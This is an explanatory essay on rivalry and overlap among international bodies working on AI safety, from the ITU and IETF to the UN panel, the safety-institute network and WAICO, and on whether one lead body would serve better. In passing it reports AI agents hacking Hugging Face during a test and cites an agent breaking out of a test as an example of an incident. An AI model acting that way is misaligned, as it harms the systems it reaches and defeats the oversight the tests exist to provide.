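# Institutional turf battles and international coordination on AI safety

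## What a turf battle is, and which bodies now work on advanced AI

A turf battle is a dispute between organisations over which of them has authority, money or membership in a field of work. Ministries have them over policy areas and police forces over cases. International organisations tend to have them over new technologies such as advanced AI, because a new technology rarely fits within any one body's founding treaty. As of December 2026, at least a dozen international bodies work on advanced AI, including UN agencies, standards committees, a series of summits, a network of government testing institutes and a new organisation based in Shanghai.

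Much of the worry about this crowding concerns severe harms from the most capable AI systems, such as loss of human control over them, large cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Some people think rivalry between the bodies stalls work on these risks, and that governments should put a single body in the lead. Others think several bodies do better than one. A third view is that states cause the splits and the agencies matter little. It is hard to judge between these views partly because people use the term "turf battle" loosely.

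Many disputes in international bodies are about aims, not turf. Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, its organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (skills, equipment and training for countries that lack them) first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). This was a policy disagreement within one forum, and moving the talks to another agency would not have changed it.

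Overlap is also common, and often harmless. A UN scientific panel now assesses AI risks, and so does the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment that grew out of the AI summits. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion in July 2026 whose participants saw the two reports as one reason different forums were converging on the same list of risks. Two groups of scientists waste some effort by surveying the same literature, but neither needs the other to stop, and a government that distrusts one report can check it against the other.

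The argument over the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, is a turf battle because it is about who should do the work. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), written for national delegations, urged governments not to extend the ITU's mandate into open Internet standards or the administration of domain names, since other bodies already handle both.

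As a rough test, a dispute is about turf if it would continue even when both bodies were certain to write the same rule. Real cases are usually mixed. Governments back whichever body is most likely to write the rule they want, which is known as forum shopping, and their policy disagreement then looks like a fight between agencies. The agencies' staff may also have their own interests in the outcome, so it can be hard to tell how much of a dispute comes from the governments and how much from the staff.

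### What organisations compete for

Mandate, meaning the tasks that a founding text or the members have authorised, matters most, because the other prizes tend to follow from it. For example, the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), from its Secretary-General to its governing Council, traces the agency's AI work to resolutions that member states passed in 2022, 2024 and 2025. It also mentions a request for more funding for that work, and describes an internal review of more than 100 AI activities that covered each one's funding and whether to expand, keep or close it. An agency can use a resolution to justify asking for money, then use the money to run programmes that support the case for the next resolution.

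International bodies also compete for members, though a government can join more than one. Kazakhstan signed the agreement that set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed, and also joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Competition for members does serious damage only when joining one body means staying out of another, or when each group of members adopts rules that the other cannot use.

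Expert time is scarce. Tanner and colleagues count a G7 summit, the UN Dialogue, an ITU summit on AI, a UN forum on the information society and a large AI conference in Shanghai, all within roughly six weeks of summer 2026. Only a big foreign ministry can staff all of these, and few people anywhere can both evaluate a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) and take part in a drafting session.

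International bodies also want standing. The ITU says its "AI for Good" events have produced "viral moments that significantly elevate ITU's visibility and credibility" in the AI field and within the UN. States want standing too. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, compares US-Chinese competition over AI with the Cold War rivalry between Washington and Moscow, and calls becoming the world's norm-setter for AI "no small feat".

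### How the ITU and the IETF decide

The longest-running turf dispute in digital technology is between the ITU and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body of engineers that writes the Internet's core protocols. The two make decisions so differently that moving a question from one to the other can change the outcome.

The ITU was founded in 1865 and is based on a treaty. It has 194 member states, and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations belong to it without the rights of a state. Its highest authority is the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years. At the conference, governments adopt the strategic and financial plans, elect the Secretary-General and the heads of the agency's three sectors, choose which states sit on the Council, and pass or revise the resolutions that guide the staff's work. Proposals come mostly from regional groups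 of states or from single governments. Delegates prefer consensus, but if they can't reach it, only governments can vote. The Internet Society attends as an observer. It can advise delegations and join informal meetings, but it has no vote and few chances to speak in the main sessions.

Article 1 of the ITU's constitution sets out the scope of its activities and resolutions fill in the detail, which leaves a good deal of room for interpretation. The agency originally dealt with international telecommunications. Since 1998 it has widened its work to information technology in general and taken on more studies of the Internet, and its members still disagree about how far this should go. The November 2026 conference in Doha did not settle the matter. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, reports that 179 member states agreed on priorities that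 include AI. However, CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* points out that the ITU's closing announcement left open questions about its role in Internet governance.

The ITU's standards sector, ITU-T, publishes technical standards called Recommendations, which are drafted by study groups of government and company experts. Companies and governments both comment on most technical texts before approval, but only governments approve texts that touch on regulation or policy. Recommendations are voluntary, but some governments make them binding by writing them into national law or into their conditions for buying equipment.

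The IETF has no member states and no formal membership. Anyone can join a working group's public mailing list, comment on a draft or write one, and people take part as individuals, regardless of who employs them. Working groups don't vote. Their chairs judge whether the group has reached "rough consensus", which means it has dealt with every serious technical objection, even if some objectors remain unconvinced. Chairs sometimes gauge opinion by asking a room to hum for or against an option. A steering group of senior engineers then reviews the text, and the IETF publishes the result as a numbered document called an RFC. No one has to use it. A protocol succeeds when companies build it into their products and network operators switch it on, and many RFCs are never deployed.

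The Internet Society holds that Internet protocols are best developed through an open, consensus-based process that charges no membership fee and lets anyone build on the results. The society is not neutral, since it is the IETF's corporate home. Its description of the procedure is accurate, but open participation favours those who can afford it. An engineer whose employer pays for years of mailing lists and meetings will shape more standards than an official from a country with no networking industry. At the ITU, that official's government has one vote, as do the United States and China. So a proposal that engineers have rejected at the IETF may still advance at the ITU if enough governments want it, and a company that dislikes an ITU Recommendation can send its engineers to the IETF.

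### The bodies at work on AI in December 2026

Most international work on AI happens in the bodies below. They form what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions in one field with no agreed hierarchy. Two of them are recent. One is the network of AI safety institutes, which started in 2024 and links government bodies that test advanced models. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's institute, AISI, lists the network's current members. The other is WAICO, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) gives the fullest account of its structure.

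| Body | Who belongs | What it can decide | Are advanced AI risks in its remit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states; companies, academics and civil society also attend | Nothing binding; it is a place to compare policies | Yes, under "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and human oversight |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | The content of its reports, which contain no policy recommendations | Yes |
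| ITU | 194 states; over 1,000 other organisations without a vote at the top level | Telecommunications treaties, its own work programme, voluntary standards | In part: security and testing of AI systems |
| UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) | 194 states | Non-binding recommendations, including one on AI ethics | Marginally; ethics, culture and rights come first |
| ODET (the UN technology envoy's office) | No members; it is part of the UN Secretariat | Nothing; it coordinates and advises | Indirectly, through support for the Panel and Dialogue |
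| OECD | Mostly high-income states | Non-binding AI principles, shared definitions, reporting schemes | In part, chiefly through incident reporting |
| G7 | Seven large advanced economies, with the EU | Political declarations | Yes, through a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; its AI treaty is open to others | A treaty that binds states which ratify it | Only through general duties to manage risk |
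| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | Voluntary standards | In part: risk management for AI of all kinds |
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Non-binding declarations | Yes at the start; later hosts widened the agenda |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU, as AISI lists them | Guidance on how to test models | Yes, closest to its core work |
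| WAICO | 37 states in August 2026, by SESEC's list; any state may join | Its Council decides and a Secretariat carries out the decisions | In its general aims, but not among its three priorities |

None of these bodies can order a company to stop training a model or send inspectors into a data centre. The only binding AI agreement in the table is the Council of Europe's convention. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce its text, which is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law and was not written with runaway systems in mind.

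Technical expertise and broad membership are also found in different bodies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has the technical staff, and it includes the United States but not China. Its mission statement described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. WAICO includes China, Russia and Brazil, but not the United States, Canada or any member of the European Union. Only the UN forums include all of these countries, and at present the Global Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

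WAICO is also the least settled entry. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the founding agreement on 6 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of 38 founding members to approve it. The organisation's stated aims include developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). Its working priorities are capacity-building, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN. The RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from post-Soviet states, adds that WAICO's functions include harmonising technical standards, which ITU-T and ISO/IEC already do. This overlap is harmless, and possibly useful, if WAICO promotes their standards among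 its members, but it could lead to a turf battle if WAICO writes its own.

### Which safety tasks need more than one country

A lot of AI safety work needs no international body. A government can test the models that companies build on its territory and pass laws to govern them. In June 2026, the United States set up a voluntary scheme by executive order, under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. No other country had to agree. But at least four tasks also need action by other countries.

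Shared risk assessment is the least contentious of them. According to UN panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Almost every other government therefore has to judge the risks of systems that foreign companies build, using evidence it cannot gather itself. Neither the US nor the Chinese government would give much weight to the other's assessment. The UN chose its 40 panel members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Even if everyone trusts such a panel, what it can achieve is limited because, as the panel argues in its own report, it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear.

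Making tests comparable is a more technical matter, because two institutes can reach different verdicts on the same model just by testing it differently. A model's score on a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network, depends on how many attempts the testers allow, which tools they supply, how they mark the answers and how hard they work to draw out the model's full ability (capability elicitation). In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice, which covers these choices and the logs that testers should keep. Its members have also run joint tests. In the third, on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK led on cybersecurity, according to Australia's Department of Industry. Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency about methods, but it would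 withhold sensitive details on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, since publishing them could help attackers and let the test questions leak into training data. Comparing results across borders therefore depends on institutes trusting each other with material they cannot publish.

Incident reporting works only if reports from different places describe the same kind of thing. An AI agent that breaks out of a test in one country is a warning to every country where developers use similar methods, if officials there hear about it and can tell what happened. California's law SB 53 has reporting provisions for four categories of risk. Even within one country, California and New York had to work to coordinate on what counts as an AI incident. Internationally, the OECD has a taxonomy of incidents, and Tanner and colleagues mention efforts to encourage its adoption.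 They note that diverging methods could weaken any assessment that spans several jurisdictions.

Agreed limits with verification are by far the hardest. A limit might cap how capable a model can be until its developer has shown certain safeguards, or ban particular kinds of training. A country that accepts such a limit alone may let its rivals take the lead, so each country will want the others to be bound too, and a way to check that they comply. In October 2026 about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards for AI systems (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). No body in the table has that power. Meanwhile, the US and China, the two states whose consent matters most, have begun to talk directly. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI was a major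 topic when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026.

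## The view that rivalry between bodies stalls safety work and calls for a lead body

Supporters of a lead body for AI think the large number of forums is one reason nobody can yet set limits on dangerous systems or check that developers keep to them. In their view, governments avoid commitments by choosing between forums, and each new organisation uses up staff and attention that a serious agreement would need. A lead body could be an agency with its own inspectors, or just a forum that the other bodies accept as the place where governments make the main rules.

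Most of the theory comes from environmental and trade policy, where governments have dealt with overlapping bodies for decades. In *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009) reviewed the arguments with climate policy in mind. They regard some fragmentation as normal and distinguish three degrees of it. Fragmentation is synergistic when one core institution includes almost every country and the others are closely tied to it, as with the ozone treaties. It is cooperative when the ties are looser and some important states stay outside the core but still work with it. It is conflictive when the bodies are largely unconnected, their basic rules clash and major states back different bodies. They found both costs and benefits in cooperative fragmentation, but no convincing argument for the conflictive kind.

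### Six considerations

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked what this history suggests for AI. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. Trade is highly centralised, mostly under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is spread across hundreds of treaties.

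One argument for a central body is that it would have more political power. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching WTO rules, so the WTO shapes agreements that it has no part in. No environmental body has that kind of authority, and environmental policies can contradict each other as a result. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree on a fix.

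Centralising is also more efficient. A single body needs only one secretariat, one set of machine-learning experts and one round of meetings. This helps poorer states and campaign groups most.

Two drawbacks of a lead body are that it can be slow and brittle. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect AI to be especially slow, because a few states hold most of the technology and companies know far more about it than most governments do. By brittleness they mean that the features that make a body powerful and stable can also make it hard to change. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled to reform its rule-making in the 1990s.

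Another argument against a central body is that international agreements rarely have both many members and strict terms. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement chose a system of pledges with few legal obligations so that the US president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left anyway. The problem may be worse with AI, because the states that lead in the technology are among those most likely to resist strict rules.

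Cihon and colleagues think the other two considerations, forum shopping and policy coordination, could favour either a lead body or separate ones. Campaigners tired of slow UN talks on landmines took the issue elsewhere and secured a ban, the Ottawa Treaty. Separate bodies can also organise themselves over time, as a patchwork of trade agreements became the WTO, but this took decades.

They concluded that a well-designed central institution could help, but that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", and they advised governments to monitor the existing bodies before deciding. Advocates of a lead body can cite them on the costs of fragmentation, but not for the claim that centralising is worth the risk.

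### How rivalry could do the damage

Rivalry could hold up safety work through at least four mechanisms, and each would leave different evidence behind.

Forum shopping can weaken terms even if nobody leaves. If other governments believe that a reluctant state might take the subject to another body, they have to choose between a strict text without that state and a softer text with it. *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Meunier, 2007) distinguishes forum shopping from two related tactics: moving between bodies to reshape the rules over time, and deliberately writing a contradictory rule in a parallel body. The paper introduces a symposium on overlapping institutions, in which Judith Kelley describes how governments choose election monitors. In 1992 Kenya's government invited the Commonwealth Secretariat, which it expected to be friendly, and refused the US-based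 Carter Center. A government that could choose who evaluates its leading AI company could likewise pick an evaluator it expected to be friendly.

States shop between forums for different reasons. *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (Busch, 2007) argues that states bringing trade complaints choose the forum whose precedent will be most useful to them later, and that some prefer to set no precedent. Sometimes the choice isn't strategic. *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime* (De Bièvre and Thomann, 2010) lists the specialisation of government agencies among the causes of forum shopping. A telecommunications ministry may take AI issues to the ITU, and an education ministry may take them to UNESCO, because those are the bodies they know.

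Forum shopping doesn't always weaken rules. Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries, because they wanted stronger protection. If forum shopping were weakening AI rules, governments that lost an argument in one body, or expected to lose it, would sponsor the same subject in another and end up with fewer obligations than in the earlier draft. A weak text alone wouldn't show this, since governments can agree on weak terms even when they have no other venue.

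The burden of repeated meetings builds more gradually. Ministries that can't staff every forum skip some meetings or send a diplomat with no technical instructions. Larger states then write most of the text, and the governments that had little say in it have less reason to apply it. Daniel Drezner, also in the symposium, argues that complexity favours great powers because their large bureaucracies can easily track many agreements. Biermann and colleagues add that smaller developing countries bargain best as a bloc, which is hard if small clubs make the real decisions.

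Attendance records would show this mechanism. As the calendar filled up, small states would send fewer people, or drop out and object late to texts they hadn't helped write. But a single body can also exhaust delegations. At the UN climate conferences of 2007 and 2008, delegates had to cover dozens of agenda items in more than thirty contact groups and informal negotiations, and they postponed many of the items.

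Organisations may also avoid hard subjects to keep their members. Staff who depend on governments for money and attendance have a reason to propose training programmes and shared principles, and to leave military AI or limits on model training to some other body, whose staff may well do the same. Alter and Meunier cite research by R. Charlie Carpenter on campaign groups, which found that important causes can go unnoticed when they fall within the remits of too many organisations, because none of them can make the cause its own. Side deals can also make the hard subjects harder to settle. *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* (Davis 2009) shows that governments settle easier trade issues elsewhere and leave the most difficult ones to the WTO, where fewer countries then have a direct stake in success.

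If this were happening with AI, a difficult subject would appear in staff papers or early drafts and disappear before members voted, and there would be some record of worry about losing particular states. Comparing these bodies with small clubs of like-minded governments would help, because if the clubs avoid the subject too, competition for members is probably not the main cause.

Finally, if bodies publish incompatible standards, developers could choose the easiest. Suppose two bodies publish different tests for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and regulators accept either. A developer will tend to pick the cheaper test, or the one its model is more likely to pass. If competitors do the same, the body with the stricter test has to relax it or lose its users. If this is happening, most developers will certify their models under the easier test, and later editions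 of the stricter test will be looser. But if a large market requires the stricter test, many developers will meet it anyway and the mismatch will do little harm.

Evidence for this last mechanism is thin. Biermann and colleagues found only limited support for a "race to the bottom" in environmental standards, though they expected the problem to grow as rules became more expensive to follow. International AI standards are mostly voluntary, so for now a developer can often ignore both tests. The mechanism would matter much more if governments made testing compulsory.

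### Why delay could cost more with AI

Delay does harm in most fields, but countries can usually make up much of the loss. The parties to the Uruguay Round waited seven and a half years for lower tariffs, then got them. An AI negotiation of the same length that ended in December 2026 would have begun in May 2019, when the best language models struggled to write a coherent page, so much of its opening draft would have been about the wrong risks.

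Some AI harms may also be irreversible. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work), no later agreement can recall every copy. Cihon and colleagues also point out that the leading states and companies can set the rules in practice while everyone else negotiates. They say forum shopping could delay rules on high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers).

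This worry became more concrete in 2026. That summer, AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, and in September the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Aguirre (2026) recounts both events in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology.

But urgency is also an argument against building a new agency. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If negotiations on an AI treaty started now and followed the same timetable, it would take effect in late 2037. Anyone who thinks the danger is close therefore needs a much faster process, or an existing body that could take the lead.

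### Proposals for a lead body

One of the more detailed designs is a few years old. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) sets out four models:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, to help experts agree on risks and opportunities
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, to set international standards against global threats, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, to give more countries access to the technology
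- an AI Safety Project, to bring leading researchers and engineers together

The UN panel now does much of what the Commission would do. No existing body resembles the Governance Organization, which is closest to what most people mean by a lead body.

A treaty could also provide the lead without a large agency. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the prospects for a framework convention on AI, a treaty in which states first agree on general aims and procedures, then add detailed protocols when they are ready. The ozone treaties developed this way.

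More recent calls are more urgent, but they don't agree on a design. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü once led the international chemical weapons watchdog. The nuclear and disease precedents suggest different designs, since the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites while the World Health Organization mostly advises and coordinates. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that a candidate for UN Secretary-General has also made the nuclear comparison. The October appeal from about 400 researchers went further by calling for enforcement.

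Some of the people most worried about AI put national action first. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning. Aguirre wants every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous work and shut out firms that can't meet basic safety requirements. A country could start on all of these measures without a new international agency, so people who worry about extreme risks don't necessarily support a lead body.

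The politics are also difficult. During the UN's opening week in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. But President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A working paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already called some fragmentation inevitable, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* warns that global AI governance may take a long time to arrive.

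### What happens if the lead body fails

If governments create a lead body, its largest members could block every decision, or the companies it oversees could come to dominate its committees. There would be nowhere else to take the work if the other forums had closed or lost their experts. Cihon and colleagues raise this problem themselves. A decentralised system would fail as badly only if all of its institutions broke at once. They also worry that a very public failure could discredit better proposals, and that a body that survives without achieving much could prevent a replacement.

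Advocates of a lead body have a fairly good reply to the worry that it could be captured. Powerful governments and companies can send people to every forum, while small states and campaign groups can't, so many forums give limited protection. Companies can also favour the venues that suit them. Cihon and colleagues noted in 2020 that leading firms had joined the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority.

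Deadlock is harder to deal with, and the reply depends on how the body is designed. Founders can schedule regular renegotiation, let the body expire unless its members renew it, or add rules in modules that willing states adopt first. The Institute for Law & AI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* similarly argues that many approaches will be too static unless they adapt to changes in AI, international law and politics. The Montreal Protocol has some of this flexibility, because countries ratify each amendment separately and some can go further than others. Even so, two years after its adoption, only three of the 13 developing countries where use of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons seemed to be rising fastest had joined. China and India agreed to ratify only after substantial changes to its basic structure.

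These safeguards make a reasonable case for a lead body that coordinates the others and leaves them in place, since the others could carry on if it failed. They make a weaker case for an agency with inspectors and binding limits. Such an agency needs the consent of the states with the most advanced AI, and those states can demand a veto as a condition of joining. If they stayed out, the agency could adopt strict rules, but it would have few of the relevant data centres to inspect.

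## The view that several bodies do better than one

The main obstacle to a strong lead agency is that the states with the most advanced AI may refuse to join one. If they do, the choice is between today's scattered institutions and whatever weaker central body those states would accept, and keeping several bodies may well be better.

Much of the theory comes from climate policy. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor 2010, a draft of an article they published in 2011) reviewed two decades of attempts to build one comprehensive climate regime. Keohane and Victor agreed that an ideal regime would work better than a scattered set of institutions. But the actual regime, built around the Kyoto Protocol, put no emission limits on developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. They also thought the regime suffered from being an "institutional monopoly",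 because its defenders dismissed rival efforts as distractions. For years the UN climate talks had no formal voting procedures, because adopting them required unanimity and oil-exporting countries refused. Kazakhstan tried and failed for more than a decade to join the group of countries that could take part in Kyoto's carbon markets.

Smaller groups sometimes achieved more. At their 2009 Pittsburgh summit, the G20 countries struggled with the broad question of regulating greenhouse gases but agreed to reduce fossil fuel subsidies. Keohane and Victor thought a regime complex had two main advantages: different states can sign different agreements, and each part can change at its own pace. In a lecture, Keohane (2010) said that governments should "make the best of a bad situation".

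They thought only some collections of bodies would work, and proposed judging a regime complex by six criteria: whether its parts fit together, whether its bodies answer to the public, whether states follow rules that suit the problem, whether the rules are clear, whether it can survive political shocks, and whether it keeps up with the science. The climate institutions of 1997 to 2008 did badly on all six. Today's AI bodies would do badly on at least the third, because almost none of their rules are binding.

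Ostrom came to a similar view from studies of local government. Her paper *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010) describes systems with many decision-making centres that are formally independent but take each other into account. Many scholars in the 1950s thought the large number of governments in a typical American metropolitan area was chaotic. Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods, and never found a large department that outperformed smaller ones in direct services to residents. In a study of 80 metropolitan areas, they rarely found two departments providing the same service to the same people.

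Ostrom still wanted a climate treaty, and thought larger units were necessary for problems such as free riding. But she objected to waiting for the treaty, because waiting "maximizes the risk involved for everyone". The police studies are only a loose guide to AI, because a bad police department mostly harms its own district, while a bad decision about a dangerous model could harm people anywhere.

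Several writers have applied these ideas to AI. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* calls attempts to consolidate AI governance premature. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) favor strengthening the existing, weak regime complex, and the Carnegie Endowment paper proposes several institutions with different members for different functions. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) draws on Ostrom to argue that a network of bodies suits AI because the technology changes quickly.

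### The argument step by step

Put together, the argument for AI makes five claims:

1. Nobody yet knows which form of AI governance works.
2. Separate bodies will try different forms and learn from each other.
3. Small groups can act before everyone else is ready.
4. Bodies that perform poorly will lose support to better ones.
5. Over time, the bodies will settle into different roles.

Governments have little experience with any method of controlling advanced AI, so it is uncertain which would work, and a single body might commit everyone to the wrong one.

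Learning from experiments is hard when no one can tell which ones worked. In 2005, representatives of 18 large cities went to London and studied policies including its charge on driving in the centre, where they could compare traffic before and after the charge began. An AI institute can similarly check whether a new test finds flaws that its staff planted in a model. But if a country adopts a safety rule and no catastrophe follows, that is very weak evidence that the rule worked, because there might have been no catastrophe anyway. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) calls the hope that institutions will experiment and learn from each other a "very glass-half full" reading, at a time when international law may be at its least legitimate.

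There is better evidence that small groups can move first. Keohane and Victor cite the North Pacific fur seal treaty, whose few members could easily watch each other and exclude outsiders. Nye (2014) argues in *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* that like-minded states can develop norms in a small club and extend them later. Trade rules partly grew this way, as a club of rich countries within the post-war trade agreement gave way to the much broader WTO.

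But outsiders may resent rules they had no part in writing. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention had 42 ratifications when Nye wrote, but Russia, China and many post-colonial states objected to its European origin and to obligations they saw as intrusions on their sovereignty. The same could happen with AI. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) proposes a separate track on advanced AI, mainly for countries with significant AI capabilities and their major companies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) objects to rules made by "small cliques" and calls for the UN to be at the core.

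Whether competition improves standards depends on who chooses the certifier. Two private schemes, the Forest Stewardship Council and the industry-based PEFC, compete to certify timber. When the UK government decided that PEFC was not transparent enough for public purchasing, PEFC had to change its governance. A government that buys AI systems could put the same pressure on their certifiers, but that pressure disappears if developers choose the certifier.

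Carbon credits are a more confusing example. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, rich countries could pay for emission cuts in poorer ones. Keohane and Victor cite studies suggesting that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits didn't represent real cuts. They blame the UN's monopoly over the rules and want rival systems to compete on quality. Yet Ostrom discusses the same scheme among the problems that critics blame on having too many actors. In one review of 93 projects, most of the consultants who were supposed to check them lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each. Some factories could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a waste gas as from selling the refrigerants they made. The scheme had a single rule-writer and many competing checkers, so it doesn't show whether rival rule-writers would have done better. It does suggest that AI evaluators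 will need some supervision, however many there are.

### Whether roles settle

New organisations sometimes avoid rivals by finding a niche. In *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Diversity in Global Governance*, a draft of their 2016 article, Abbott, Green and Keohane used a theory of how populations of businesses grow and shrink to explain why private bodies that write environmental and social standards had multiplied while governments were creating fewer intergovernmental organisations. Private bodies are cheap to set up and can change course quickly, so they often move into work that nobody else is doing, though many fail.

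Intergovernmental organisations are slow to set up because diverse governments have to agree on votes, money and oversight. The parties to the Kyoto Protocol voted in 2001 to create a fund for adapting to climate change, but the fund didn't approve its first project until 2010. These organisations also tend to have broad mandates and to expand until they fill them. For example, the secretariat of the UN's desertification convention gave climate change disproportionate attention because money was available for it, and the UN climate convention rejected the secretariat's attempts to set up joint work. In a related paper, Abbott, Green and Keohane write that intergovernmental organisations try to dominate and protect their "turf".

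The niche theory gives only limited support to the idea that AI bodies will settle into distinct roles, because many of the main ones are intergovernmental. They don't seem to have done so yet. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) reports on a 2025 study of more than a hundred AI institutions, which found that they were only weakly differentiated by function.

Governments can sort out some of the overlap between bodies themselves. States that belong to two overlapping bodies are subject to both sets of rules, so they have a reason to make the rules compatible even when they disagree about how. After sharp disputes over trade in genetically modified crops, for example, a division of labour emerged between the WTO and the Cartagena Protocol, a UN treaty on biosafety. *Ordering global governance complexes*, a study of civil aviation, describes how states can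 also merge bodies, dissolve them or rewrite their mandates.

Having two bodies works best when the important states belong to both. With AI, they often don't. China is in WAICO and the United States is in the network of AI safety institutes, but neither country is in both, so neither can adjust the two bodies' roles from the inside.

### Several forums as insurance

Another argument for several forums is that one may succeed where others fail. Suppose, for illustration, that three forums each have a 30% chance of reaching a useful agreement on dangerous AI, and that their results are independent. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance of at least one agreement is about 66%.

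That result depends heavily on the forums' chances being independent. If every forum needs only the consent of the same two governments, all three succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 30%. In an intermediate case, there might be a 50% chance that the two governments consent, after which each forum has a separate 60% chance of finishing the job. Each forum still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of at least one agreement is about 47%.

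| Illustrative assumptions | Chance of at least one agreement |
|---|---|
| One forum with a 30% chance | 30% |
| Three independent forums with a 30% chance each | 66% |
| Three forums that need the same two governments (50%), then succeed separately (60% each) | 47% |
| Three forums whose results depend entirely on the same two governments' consent | 30% |
| Three independent forums that share scarce staff, with an 11% chance each | 30% |

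The last row assumes that running more forums spreads the same diplomats and experts more thinly. If having three forums cuts each one's chance of reaching an agreement from 30% to about 11%, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 30%, no better than with a single forum. The calculation also assumes that any one agreement would be enough. If safety required three agreements, say one on testing, one on incidents and one on limits to training, then three independent forums with a 30% chance each would have less than a 3% chance of producing all three.

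Backup forums are more useful for some tasks than for others. Any of several groups of countries could develop a good method of testing models without waiting for both the US and Chinese governments, so extra forums probably help with that. Limits on training the most capable models need both governments, so a third or fourth forum would add much less.

### The case for a narrow ITU mandate

Supporters of having several bodies often point to the Internet. The Internet Society argues that multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers and civil society take part alongside governments, "enabled the Internet to thrive". On this view, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) helped by not interfering, because engineers could design protocols and companies could adopt them without waiting for governments to vote.

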